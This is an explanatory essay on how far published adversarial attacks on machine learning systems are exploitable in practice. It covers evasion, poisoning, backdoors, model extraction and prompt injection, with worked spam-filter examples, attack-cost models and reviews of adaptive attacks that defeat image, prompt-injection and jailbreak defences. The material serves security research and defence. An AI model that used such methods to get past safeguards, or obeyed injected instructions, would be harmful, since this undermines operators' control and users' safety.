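# Practical exploitability of published adversarial attacks on machine learning systems

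## What an attack on a machine learning system is, and when it is exploitable

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Some attacks make the program give a wrong answer. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead an image classifier to label it a speed limit sign. Other attacks extract private information from the program or let an outsider steer it. The research began with email spam filters. In 2004 researchers showed that small changes to a message could defeat the filters' simple statistical classifiers, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute such changes for neural networks. The literature then grew very fast, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, counts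 more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

Most of these papers report what researchers did to a model in an experiment. How much of this a criminal could do to a product in use depends on facts about the product and the criminal that the experiment often leaves out.

### The model and the system around it

A machine learning model is a function that turns an input into an output, using parameters learned from examples. The model in a simple spam filter takes a list of numbers describing a message (its features, such as the number of links or how often certain words occur) and returns a score. If the score is above zero, the filter labels the message as spam.

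Mail providers run that function as part of a larger system. Some code has to strip the formatting from each message and compute the features. There will also be a list of blocked senders, a limit on how much mail a new account may send, a rule for handling borderline scores, and probably some people who look at complaints. The machine learning system is all of this together, including the model. Some inputs never reach a model because an earlier rule has dealt with them, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, a position paper by academics and industry engineers.

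In their account, Facebook has four layers of defence against spam, and a spammer has to get past all of them. The first looks for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for patterns of activity that ordinary users don't show. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, and the classifiers that research papers usually attack are mostly used there.

Security researchers use a threat model to state what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Apruzzese and colleagues complain that threat models in this field tend to cover only the machine learning model, not the rest of the system. Under such a threat model, a spammer who knows every parameter of the classifier would count as having perfect knowledge, even if they knew nothing about the code that prepares its input.

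### The main kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might reword a message until the filter lets it through. When the attacker finds the change by optimization, usually keeping it small, the altered input is called an adversarial example.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants data in the training set to change what the model learns. Spam filters are exposed to this because they keep learning from new mail, some of which comes from spammers. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the spam contains long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate messages. A backdoor attack is a type of poisoning that trains the model to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a particular trigger, such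 as an odd phrase in the footer, appears in the input.

Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. A spammer could send a filter many messages, record the verdicts and train a copy on both. Extraction is often a step towards another attack. Here, the spammer could use the copy to look for ways to get past the original filter.

Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker works out whether a given record, such as one person's email, was in the training data. One of the simplest methods relies on the fact that training lowers a model's error on its training examples. If the model's error on the email is lower than its average error on those examples, the attacker guesses that the email was among them. The attack matters most where membership is itself a secret, as in a medical study of people with a rare disease.

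Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which receive their operator's instructions and other people's text in the same input. The attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. For example, if a provider used a language model to sort mail, a spam message could include a line telling the model to file it as important. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) calls this form "indirect" because the attacker may never interact with the model, which instead receives the instructions through a web page, ticket or email.

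All of these attacks depend on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and the attack also depends on whether those outputs are numerical scores or only labels. An attacker without white-box access to the target can try a transfer attack, which builds the adversarial example on a substitute model with white-box access and then uses it on the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

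Papers don't always use the terms "white-box" and "black-box" in the same way. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "white-box" attacker lacks the training data, and another whose "black-box" attacker starts with ready-made models for the same task as the target. Two attacks with the same label can therefore differ greatly in what a criminal needs to carry them out.

### The adversarial example as an optimization problem

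Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its loss small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

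where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change. $S$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The usual choice is every change that moves no single feature by more than some small amount $\epsilon$. For images this is a rough stand-in for "a person would see the same picture", and Mądry and colleagues list better notions of similarity as work still to do.

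A deep network has no formula for the maximum, so attackers search for it with the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each feature changes. This is called a gradient-based attack. The simplest version, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), takes one step, moving each feature by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Stronger versions take many small steps and pull the input back inside the allowed set after each one.

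For a linear model the single step is exact, so one can do the whole attack by hand. Suppose a spam filter uses three features, rescaled to comparable units: exclamation marks (weight 0.5), words typical of ordinary correspondence (weight −1), and links to unfamiliar sites (weight 2). The filter multiplies each feature by its weight, adds up the results plus a constant, and classifies the message as spam if the total is positive. One message scores 0.6, and the attacker may change each feature by at most $\epsilon = 0.2$.

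To lower the score, the attacker reduces the features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. Fewer exclamation marks take off 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. More ordinary words take off 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and fewer links take off 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The total fall is

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.2 \times (0.5 + 1 + 2) = 0.2 \times 3.5 = 0.7$$

and the score drops from 0.6 to −0.1. The label flips and the message reaches the inbox. Any $\epsilon$ above about 0.17 would have been enough (0.6 divided by 3.5).

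Random changes of the same size would probably have failed. Three features that each move up or down by 0.2 give eight combinations, and only the one above flips the label; the next best leaves the score at 0.1. With more features, the advantage of chosen changes over random ones grows much larger, because random changes mostly cancel out while chosen ones add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after they moved each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white in the worst direction for the model. People could still read the digits easily.

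So far the attacker has only changed numbers, but a spammer has to send an email. Suppose the spam earns nothing without its links. The third feature then can't change, and changing the other two can lower the score by at most 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, which leaves the message in the spam folder with a score of 0.3. However, a real spammer isn't bound by the 0.2 limit. A long paragraph of harmless prose at the bottom of the message might raise the second feature by 0.7, which brings the score to −0.1 with no other change. A result obtained under the limit therefore doesn't directly show what a spammer can do, because the limit permits some impractical changes and excludes some practical ones.

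### What has to hold before an attack becomes an exploit

Companies pay penetration testers to try to break into their systems. Allahbakhsh and colleagues write that a tester who finds a weakness must also show that an attacker could use it under realistic assumptions, and that doing so would damage something the owner cares about. They apply the same standard to AI and don't count every model error as a successful attack.

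To meet that standard, a published attack on a machine learning system must satisfy five conditions. The attacker must have the access that the attack assumes. The altered input must be able to exist as a real file, page or object, and it must still work after preprocessing. The attack must succeed as often as the attacker needs, and it must be worth the effort. An attack on a spam filter, for example, can fail to meet any of these conditions.

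**Access.** The provider keeps the filter's parameters on its own servers, so a white-box attack is impossible unless the spammer steals them or the provider uses a published model. Black-box attacks need to query the filter, typically fewer than 1,000 times per adversarial example for recent methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues. That is a small number for the field, but a lot of near-identical messages from one account, and Facebook's first layer exists partly to stop such rapid probing. The spammer also needs to see the filter's verdict. They could open an account with the provider and email themselves to learn whether a message reaches the inbox, but this wouldn't reveal its score, or perhaps whether it would reach other people's inboxes.

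A crude attack can meet the access condition where a more powerful one fails, because it needs much less access. In a 2005 paper on "good word" attacks, Lowd and Meek added words common in legitimate mail to spam, without using any feedback from the filter. The added words got half of the previously blocked spam past each of the two types of filter they tested.

An exploitable attack must produce a **real object**, such as a program or an email, and not just a list of features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) studied this condition for software in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, and most of their findings also apply to email. A message is easy to convert into features, but converting features back into a message is often impossible, since many messages can share one list of features and some lists match no message. An optimizer might produce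 a list in which a word appears −0.2 times, or one with more links and no web addresses. Even a possible change can alter other features. For example, adding a paragraph to raise the count of ordinary words also makes the message longer, and length may be a feature with its own weight. Pierazzi and colleagues call these by-products side-effect features.

They also require that the altered object still serves its purpose and looks plausible to a person who inspects it. For spam, these two requirements are nearly the same. A message full of unrelated prose may get past the filter but fail to sell anything, because the recipient can see that something is wrong with it.

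**Preprocessing.** A spammer can try to hide the extra prose from the reader, for example by using white letters on a white background. If the provider's code removes invisible text before computing the features, the model never receives the good words and the score goes back to 0.6. Rare characters that look like ordinary letters fail in the same way if the code first converts them to ordinary letters. Pierazzi and colleagues describe a similar case in Android malware, where an earlier published attack added unneeded entries to the file in which an app declares its permissions. A simple check for unused permissions would undo that attack.

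**Repetition.** One delivered spam message is worth almost nothing, so a spammer's attack has to work many times. After thousands of copies have gone out, some recipients will report them, and the provider can block the text with a simple rule or retrain the model. The spammer may find it hard to learn from the failure. Apruzzese and colleagues report that attackers blocked at Facebook usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and that the same post can get different responses at different times for reasons outside the attacker's control. Repetition matters much less to other criminals, such as someone who needs a single employee of a single bank to open an attachment once.

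An attack is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the money and effort it takes, and if it compares well with easier ways to reach the same goal, such as switching to a new sender address. Poisoning a spam filter can succeed technically and still gain the spammer little. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviewed one experiment in which the poisoned filter became more likely to treat messages as spam, so it blocked more legitimate mail. That harms the filter's users but doesn't deliver the spammer's message. The spammer gains only if users get annoyed enough to switch the filter off, and then rival spammers gain too. The same result could be worthwhile to a saboteur who wants to disrupt a company's email, so whether an attack is worth carrying out depends on the attacker's goal in the threat model.

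The conditions are demanding, but research attacks can meet several of them at once. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack on a malware detector that transplants pieces of code between Android apps, and tested it on a collection of 170,000 apps. The attack took a few minutes on average to produce each evasive app, both against the detector and against a hardened version of it. The apps were real files, designed to keep working and to withstand preprocessing. The experiment did not involve getting an app past an app store's other checks or making money from it.

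### Five levels of evidence

An attack can meet some conditions and not others, so a statement such as "researchers have broken spam filters" could mean several things. Knowing where the attack took place and who carried it out helps clarify the meaning.

| Level | What happened | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory model | Researchers defeat a model that they trained or downloaded, often by editing its features directly | The model has the weakness | Whether any real input can trigger it, and how the rest of a system would respond |
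| 2. Replica of a system | Researchers rebuild the preprocessing and rules as well, and feed in real files or messages | A real input can carry the attack through a system of that design | Whether the products on the market resemble the replica |
| 3. Production system tested by researchers | Researchers defeat a product in use | The product had the weakness on that date, for someone with the researchers' access and skill | Whether criminals would find it worthwhile, and whether it lasts |
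| 4. Attempt in the wild | Real attackers try it on real targets | Someone thought it worth the effort | Whether it worked |
| 5. Harm in the wild | A real attack causes a loss | Every obstacle gave way at least once | How common this is, and whether the model or some other part of the system was at fault |

The experiment with handwritten digits is at the first level. Strictly speaking, Lowd and Meek's filters are too, although any spammer can add words to a real message. The Android attack is at or near the second level, since actual apps went through the detector's own feature extraction.

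Email also provides an example of the third level. Vassilev and colleagues mention researchers who trained a substitute for the security company Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real product. They list this as a demonstration that did not lead to attacks in the wild. At the fourth level, they report several large campaigns around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam filter. They give no figure for how much extra spam arrived as a result.

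Published research is concentrated at the lower levels. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found that 20% included experiments on real systems. Evidence of attacks in the wild is even scarcer, partly because it is hard to recognise. An analyst who finds a message or web page that evaded a model can seldom tell whether its maker computed a gradient or guessed well, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that being completely certain would require asking the attacker.

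## The case that published attacks seldom matter in practice

One explanation for the shortage of recorded attacks is that attackers seek profit and therefore use the cheapest method that works, which is usually not an optimized attack on the model. If this is right, defenders should spend their money elsewhere.

Three groups of researchers have made parts of this case. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences against adversarial examples studied "toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. Apruzzese and colleagues argued that every threat model should include the costs to both the attacker and the defender. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023, revised 2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, went further and advised most companies not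 to build attack-resistant models for now.

Some practitioners agree. Apruzzese and colleagues reprint a 2022 Twitter exchange in which Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked why he should prioritize adversarial examples when detectors already missed so many attacks of more common kinds. He thought computing an adversarial example was easy, and that it was harder to build a tool that could produce many varied attacks with no shared telltale pattern. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

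### The return on an attack

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $s$, brings the attacker a value $V$ if it succeeds, and costs $C$ either way. Its expected net return is

$$sV - C$$

A hypothetical fraudster would gain 1,000 by getting past a detector. An optimized attack works 90% of the time and costs 600 in skill, time and computing, so it nets 0.9 × 1,000 − 600 = 300 on average. A crude trick works 40% of the time and costs 20, so it nets 0.4 × 1,000 − 20 = 380 on average. The crude trick is more profitable, even though it fails more often than it works.

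These numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If the optimized attack costs 100 instead of 600, it nets 800 and is easily the better choice. It remains the better choice as long as it costs less than 520.

Costs can fall that far if someone publishes working code, or if the attacker builds a tool once and reuses it. If 550 of the original 600 goes into building the tool and 50 into each use, the average cost drops to 100 after eleven targets. Berlin was in effect betting that Sophos would recognise the tool before an attacker reached that many. AI may also be making attack code cheaper to write. CIO Dive, citing figures from the security company VulnCheck, reported that exploits for ordinary software flaws rose 16.5% in 2025. It linked much of the rise to AI-generated code, though much of that code didn't work.

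The value of the target matters too. With the original costs and a prize of 10,000, the optimized attack nets 8,400 and the crude trick 3,980. The optimized attack is better for any prize above 1,160. "Attackers use the cheapest method that works" is therefore only a rule of thumb, and it is least reliable for valuable targets, where a higher chance of success is worth paying for. Apruzzese and colleagues apply the economic argument to spammers, who gain too little from each post to justify putting much work into it.

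Attackers may want something other than money. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who must get past an automated filter to harass another person by posting compromising images of them. Governments attack systems to gather intelligence. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that a cost estimate would mean little for an attacker with unlimited resources, but add that even nation-states have limits. The premise about profit therefore still holds if it means that attackers weigh the money and effort an attack takes against whatever they want from it. However, this weaker premise predicts crude tricks only where attackers have little to gain or the optimized attack takes a lot of money or effort.

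### What two contests show about cost

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting its queries to the target. Apruzzese and colleagues found, using data from a 2021 contest in evading phishing detectors, that this measure can be badly misleading.

The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and access to seven detectors that each returned the probability that a page was phishing. Contestants had to edit the HTML without changing how the page looked, and a page evaded a detector if the detector gave it a score below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants by the number of evasions and then by the number of queries.

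Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners used the fewest queries, about half as many as the third team, but they were two people who took 42 days, while the third team was one person who took 12. If everyone worked throughout, the winners spent 84 person-days and the third team spent 12.

The winners probably didn't work throughout the contest, since they made their first submission on day 31 and reported waiting to see how others did. The contest gives a good reason to distrust query counts, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for labour because nobody logged the hours worked.

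The contest also doesn't clearly support the sceptics. The fourth team seems to have automated its attack, and Apruzzese and colleagues think it needed little human effort. The winners had considered training a copy of the detectors, but that would have taken many queries and the scoring rewarded using few, so they used expert knowledge to edit the HTML instead. A criminal who could query a detector freely might have found the fourth team's approach the easiest.

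A malware contest held the year before is better evidence for the sceptics. Contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and had to disguise them without breaking them. The winning defence included a layer to catch people probing the detector, and it stopped 77% of the disguised malware submitted. But the winning attackers got all their programs past every detector, mostly by embedding the malware in another program. They said that known, simple techniques were enough.

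### Easier routes to the same goal

Gilmer and colleagues criticise defence papers in which the attacker receives a correctly classified input and may change it only slightly. They ask which real attackers face that restriction. Some attackers can choose their own starting point. Some need only preserve the content, produce something that looks plausible, or keep a piece of malware working, and others can submit anything they like.

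One of their examples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and needs to get past software that looks for copies. The viewers want to see the fight and don't mind if the picture is cropped, so an invisible change has no advantage over a visible one. Real pirates crop the picture or film a television screen.

Another example is a television advert with a hidden command for a voice assistant. Hiding the command is useful only if someone is in the room who might otherwise notice it. But then the assistant must also carry it out without replying aloud, since a spoken confirmation would reveal the attack.

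Gilmer and colleagues propose checking whether attackers can reach their goal without causing a labelling error. If they can, studying labelling errors may miss what matters for that system's security. Raff and colleagues describe such a case in medicine. Researchers have shown that small changes to a medical scan can alter a model's diagnosis, but an attacker who could change scans undetected would find it easier to edit the patient's record. Malware authors also have an easy alternative to optimizing against an antivirus model. They can use "packers", widely available programs that obscure a file's contents.

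I think these examples support a narrower claim than "published attacks seldom matter". The pirate's cropped video still fools a machine learning model, so it is an evasion attack, and by Gilmer and colleagues' definition it is an adversarial example. The pirate just doesn't need to use the gradient or limit the size of the change. Published attacks can also be crude, such as the "good word" attack on spam filters, which took little effort. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam and malware from their critique.

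They didn't want the research to stop. In their paper's conclusion, which the blog Boing Boing (2019) quoted, they recommend presenting most of this research as a contribution to core machine learning, alongside new work on realistic threat models.

### When a defence is worth its cost

Even if attackers usually prefer cheaper methods, whether a company should spend its money elsewhere depends on what the defence costs and how much loss it prevents.

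Raff and colleagues work this out for models trained to resist adversarial examples, which the field calls robust models. These usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $z$ the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the normal model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, the two models break even when

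$$z = pA$$

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, a robust replacement can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, and so must be at least 94.05% accurate, before counting the extra cost of training.

The assumption that all errors cost the same does a lot of work here. A lender can often recover a mistaken loan from an honest customer, but not from a fraudster who has moved the money abroad. Raff and colleagues accept that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. If an error caused by an attack costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary one, their equation gives a break-even point of

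$$z = \frac{kpA}{1 - p + kp}$$

With $k = 10$, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to about 8.7 percentage points. With $k = 100$, it is about 48 points, so a bank could use the same model to justify a robust system.

The other difficulty is that nobody has measured $p$. Raff and colleagues estimate it for each combination of attack and access, using what they describe as their own judgment. They put it near zero for poisoning and for any attack that needs white-box access. They think companies can handle model extraction and privacy attacks without robust models. The only category they call realistic is evasion with partial or black-box access.

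A company's priorities are also a poor guide to total harm. Apruzzese and colleagues imagine ransomware that evades a commercial detector. The customer pays the ransom, while the detector's vendor may lose almost nothing because its contract protects it. The vendor could reasonably decide that a better detector isn't worth building, even if its customers would benefit from one.

### Raff and colleagues' review of real-world cases

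Raff and colleagues examined eight cases. Most came from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. The rest were prominent papers that claimed practical relevance. The researchers looked for reasons to doubt that each case showed a real-world risk. For example, an attacker might have an easier alternative or gain nothing from success. In other cases, an ordinary control would have helped, or the only "attackers" were researchers.

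| Case | Their reservation | Control they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Text strings that made malware look harmless to Cylance's antivirus product | Researchers reported it; no confirmed criminal use | A robust model, one of the few workable options |
| Copying a translation service through queries | Academic test of one language pair; little reason to steal it | None needed |
| A facial recognition company's code and training data exposed online | Outsiders reported it; no confirmed criminal use | Offline storage, watermarked data, match-or-no-match answers, and a robust model |
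| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic test; the patch attracts attention; easier alternatives exist | Cropping, changing thresholds, human checks |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter with a copied model | Researchers reported it; other parts of the system still worked | None needed |
| Deepfakes that passed a Chinese government tax system's face check | Ordinary controls would have prevented much of it | Fingerprints, in-person registration, cryptographic keys |
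| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None, but neither side needed machine learning | None needed |
| A sound that fools voice verification | Academic test; needs a known room and distance | Accept calls only from registered devices |

The review supports the view that many "real-world" attacks are demonstrations, but the tax case was a real fraud worth $77 million. Raff and colleagues are probably right that a better identity check would have prevented much of it. That is useful advice for other tax offices, but it doesn't make the attack unimportant.

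The claim that attackers have an easier alternative is central to the economic argument, but as an objection it applies only to the hat. A more common objection, which applies to four of the eight cases, is that the attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants.

Raff and colleagues report finding no examples of black-box poisoning, but they excluded attacks that people carried out by hand. This left out at least one example, the attack on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter until users taught it to post racist messages.

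Their general recommendations are mostly familiar security practice:

- Sign each training example and its label cryptographically, so that later tampering is detectable.
- Add calibrated noise to the model's answers (a form of differential privacy), which limits what they reveal about any one person's data.
- Make users register with a credit card or key before they can query the model.
- Put hand-written rules around the model, and retrain it regularly so that old attacks stop working.
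- Have people check a random sample of predictions, which also gives an upper estimate of $p$.

These controls have gaps. Signatures don't detect examples that were already poisoned when they arrived, though Raff and colleagues note that poisoning data before it arrives is harder for the attacker. Random checks are good at finding common attacks, but if one input in 100,000 is an attack, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including one.

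Improving ordinary security can also change which attack is most profitable. In the fraudster's case, if better rules cut the crude trick's success rate from 40% to 30%, its return falls from 380 to 280, and the optimized attack becomes the better choice even if its cost stays the same. Raff and colleagues concede that if a company improves only its standard security, the adversarial attack will eventually be the easiest way in. They want companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, and they think governments, banks and firms whose models other companies build on should prioritize it now.

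### How often attackers use ordinary software flaws

Security researchers record published vulnerabilities in ordinary software in a public list, where each has a CVE number. Only about 6% of them have ever shown signs of being exploited by attackers, according to *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, an analysis by the security research firm Cyentia.

Exploitation rates are lower over shorter periods. CIO Dive reported a rate below 1% for 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found confirmed exploitation of 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI assistance, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities in those six months.

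So it would be normal for most published attacks on machine learning to go unused. This is a reason not to treat every paper as an emergency, but companies still patch software because they can't be sure in advance which flaws will be in the 6% that attackers exploit. The comparison is loose, because a CVE number refers to a flaw in a particular product, whereas a paper often describes a method tested only on a laboratory model. That might make the rate for papers lower, although a method that works may apply to many products.

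Cyentia also found that 38% of current exploitation attempts target flaws published more than ten years ago, which fits the idea that attackers avoid unnecessary effort. Among vulnerabilities that attackers eventually use, only half are first attacked within about 139 days of publication, so a few months without attacks isn't much reassurance.

### Attacks that nobody has observed

All of these rates include only observed exploitation, so they may leave out attacks that nobody detected. In ordinary software, attackers often exploit a flaw before it is public. VulnCheck, which also counts only detected attacks, found evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication for about 29% of the known exploited vulnerabilities in its 2025 data and about 23% in the first half of 2026.

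Optimized attacks on models are harder to recognise. Suppose criminals carry out 100 such attacks and analysts have a 1% chance of recognising each one, independently of the others. The chance that they recognise none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they had a 50% chance of recognising each one, the chance of missing all 100 would be effectively zero. The absence of recorded attacks is therefore strong evidence that attacks are rare only if analysts had a reasonable chance of recognising them.

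Researchers can also miss attacks because of how they choose their samples. When Apruzzese and colleagues checked phishing pages for adversarial examples, they started from pages that a commercial detector had classified with low confidence, so their sample left out any page the detector had classified as safe with high confidence.

Still, the objection is weaker for criminals who make money at scale, because their victims notice missing money even if they can't explain how it happened. If optimized attacks were behind a large share of fraud or malware infections, investigators would probably have traced some of them by now. A spy who needs to get one file past one detector leaves much less to find, and may be willing to pay far more for a reliable attack.

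Apruzzese and colleagues saw a similar difference in the Sophos exchange. Berlin was talking about attacks at scale, whereas researchers often have a subtle attacker in mind. The economic argument is fairly convincing for attacks at scale but applies much less to subtle attackers, whose targets may be valuable enough to justify the extra cost and whose successes are less likely to be recorded.

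## The case that published attacks are warnings to act on

The economic argument is about what attackers choose to do at current prices. Researchers who publish attacks usually ask whether a defence would hold if a capable person tried to beat it. They think this matters even if nobody has tried yet, because a company that waits for the first recorded crime may no longer be able to fix the problem.

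People who treat published attacks as warnings reason that a company can't count on keeping a defence secret, so the defence has to work against someone who knows its design. Attacks improve and require fewer resources over time, while many systems stay in use for years. Somebody will probably find the weakness eventually, and it is better if the first person to find it publishes it.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Anthropic, made much of this case in a personal essay, *Why I attack* (Carlini, 2024). He admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, but he also argues that nobody can fix a weakness they don't know about. He says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined. He is also an author of five of the papers discussed below, so much of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Outsiders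 can at least check it by testing whether the attacks work on the published code.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Since the 1880s, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows how a cipher works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply this rule to defences for language models in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and also give the attacker plenty of computing power. They want to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours.

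One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, relies partly on a hidden prompt. Their attack succeeded 76% of the time without explicit knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when they assumed an attacker who knew the paper and the code, so secrecy prevented about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

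Parameters can leak too. Carlini describes an attack that recovered part of an OpenAI language model through its public interface for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI changed the interface before he and his co-authors published. A week later, other researchers published the same attack, which they had found independently. Withholding the paper would therefore not have kept the method from others for long, although both groups were researchers.

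Carlini's best example of a system that stays in place is Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago. Artists use it to add noise to their images so that a model trained on them performs poorly. Anyone can download the images, wait some months for an attack on Glaze to appear, and then train on them. The artists can't update copies already downloaded. Carlini wrote the essay in reply to Zhao, who had criticised his motives.

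The owner of a hosted language model, however, can change it overnight. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, note that companies often update such models without announcing it. The claim that attacks improve while systems stay the same is therefore strong for published data and downloaded models, but much weaker for online services.

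### Why a defence can pass old tests and fail new ones

In an adaptive evaluation, the tester knows how a defence works and designs attacks to defeat it. Without such an evaluation, a defence can look strong merely because it interferes with existing attack programs.

The spam filter from earlier shows how this can happen. An attacker lowered a message's score from 0.6 to −0.1 by moving each feature by 0.2. Suppose the provider now rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing the score, and the message still scores 0.6. After rounding, a tiny change in a feature usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The provider runs a standard attack, sees it fail and concludes that the filter is secure.

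An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient. The original filter's gradient still gives the right directions, and rounding to the nearest 0.1 does not remove a shift of 0.2. The score falls by 0.7 as before and the message reaches the inbox, because the provider has hidden the gradient without fixing the weakness.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed that their defence resisted white-box attackers, and seven of the defences relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless.

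Athalye and colleagues replaced steps like rounding with smooth approximations when computing the gradient. They averaged the gradient over many random draws if a defence altered its input at random, and rewrote the problem in other variables if a very long computation made the gradient vanish or explode.

The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partly, while staying within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Under attack, four of the defended models classified no images correctly, two scored 5% and 9%, and the partly defeated one scored 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy. That is a poor score for a product, but the attacks didn't contradict what its designers had claimed.

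These were laboratory models, so nobody's security was at stake, but the results show that a failed attack is weak evidence that a model is secure. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that none does. They also list signs that a test was too weak. One sign is that an attack fails even when it is allowed to change an image without limit. It could then replace the image entirely, so the attack must be faulty if it still fails.

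### The same failure in language models

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Some add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, or run hidden checks. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

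Adaptive attacks often succeeded far more frequently than older ones. Two defences that reinforce the user's instructions let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a fixed test set, but over 95% of adaptive ones. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 2% and 96%. The most resistant of the four filters still failed 71% of the time.

Researchers outside this group have reported similar failures. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler defeated a defence called Circuit Breakers every time after making three changes to an attack from the defence's original evaluation. Nasr and colleagues also achieved a 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers, using a different method.

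Nasr and colleagues found that people were better attackers than programs. In their online contest, over 500 participants collectively succeeded on every test in a selected set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favors the humans, since a success by any one of them counted.

Rando and colleagues think this reliance on human attackers is one reason progress has become hard to measure. With images, researchers could agree on a small permitted change and a clear error, and a program could search for the worst case. Text has no comparable limit, and nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model makes mistakes too. When a company changes its product, others can't repeat the test.

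These problems also make attack papers harder to interpret. Rando and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to repeat some harmful text. The model may comply, but the user gains nothing because they already had the text.

Some newer defences may do better. *APEX* (2026) presents a defence for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools and take actions. It reports that in the designers' own tests on two benchmarks, no adaptive attack succeeded and the agents stayed useful. The designers left out the result from a third benchmark because the adaptive method they tried there was hardly better than the original attacks and put too little pressure on the defence.

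An independent test would need a stronger attacker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes one for defences that restrict an agent's actions. The attacker knows the restrictions and tries several strategies, including persuading the person who approves the agent's requests. If the attacker's success rate stays near zero, that would be good evidence that these defences are stronger than the earlier ones.

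### Automating the attacker

Adaptive attacks take expert labour, which is one reason researchers often skip them and the main reason sceptics think criminals will too. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured whether language models could do this work unaided.

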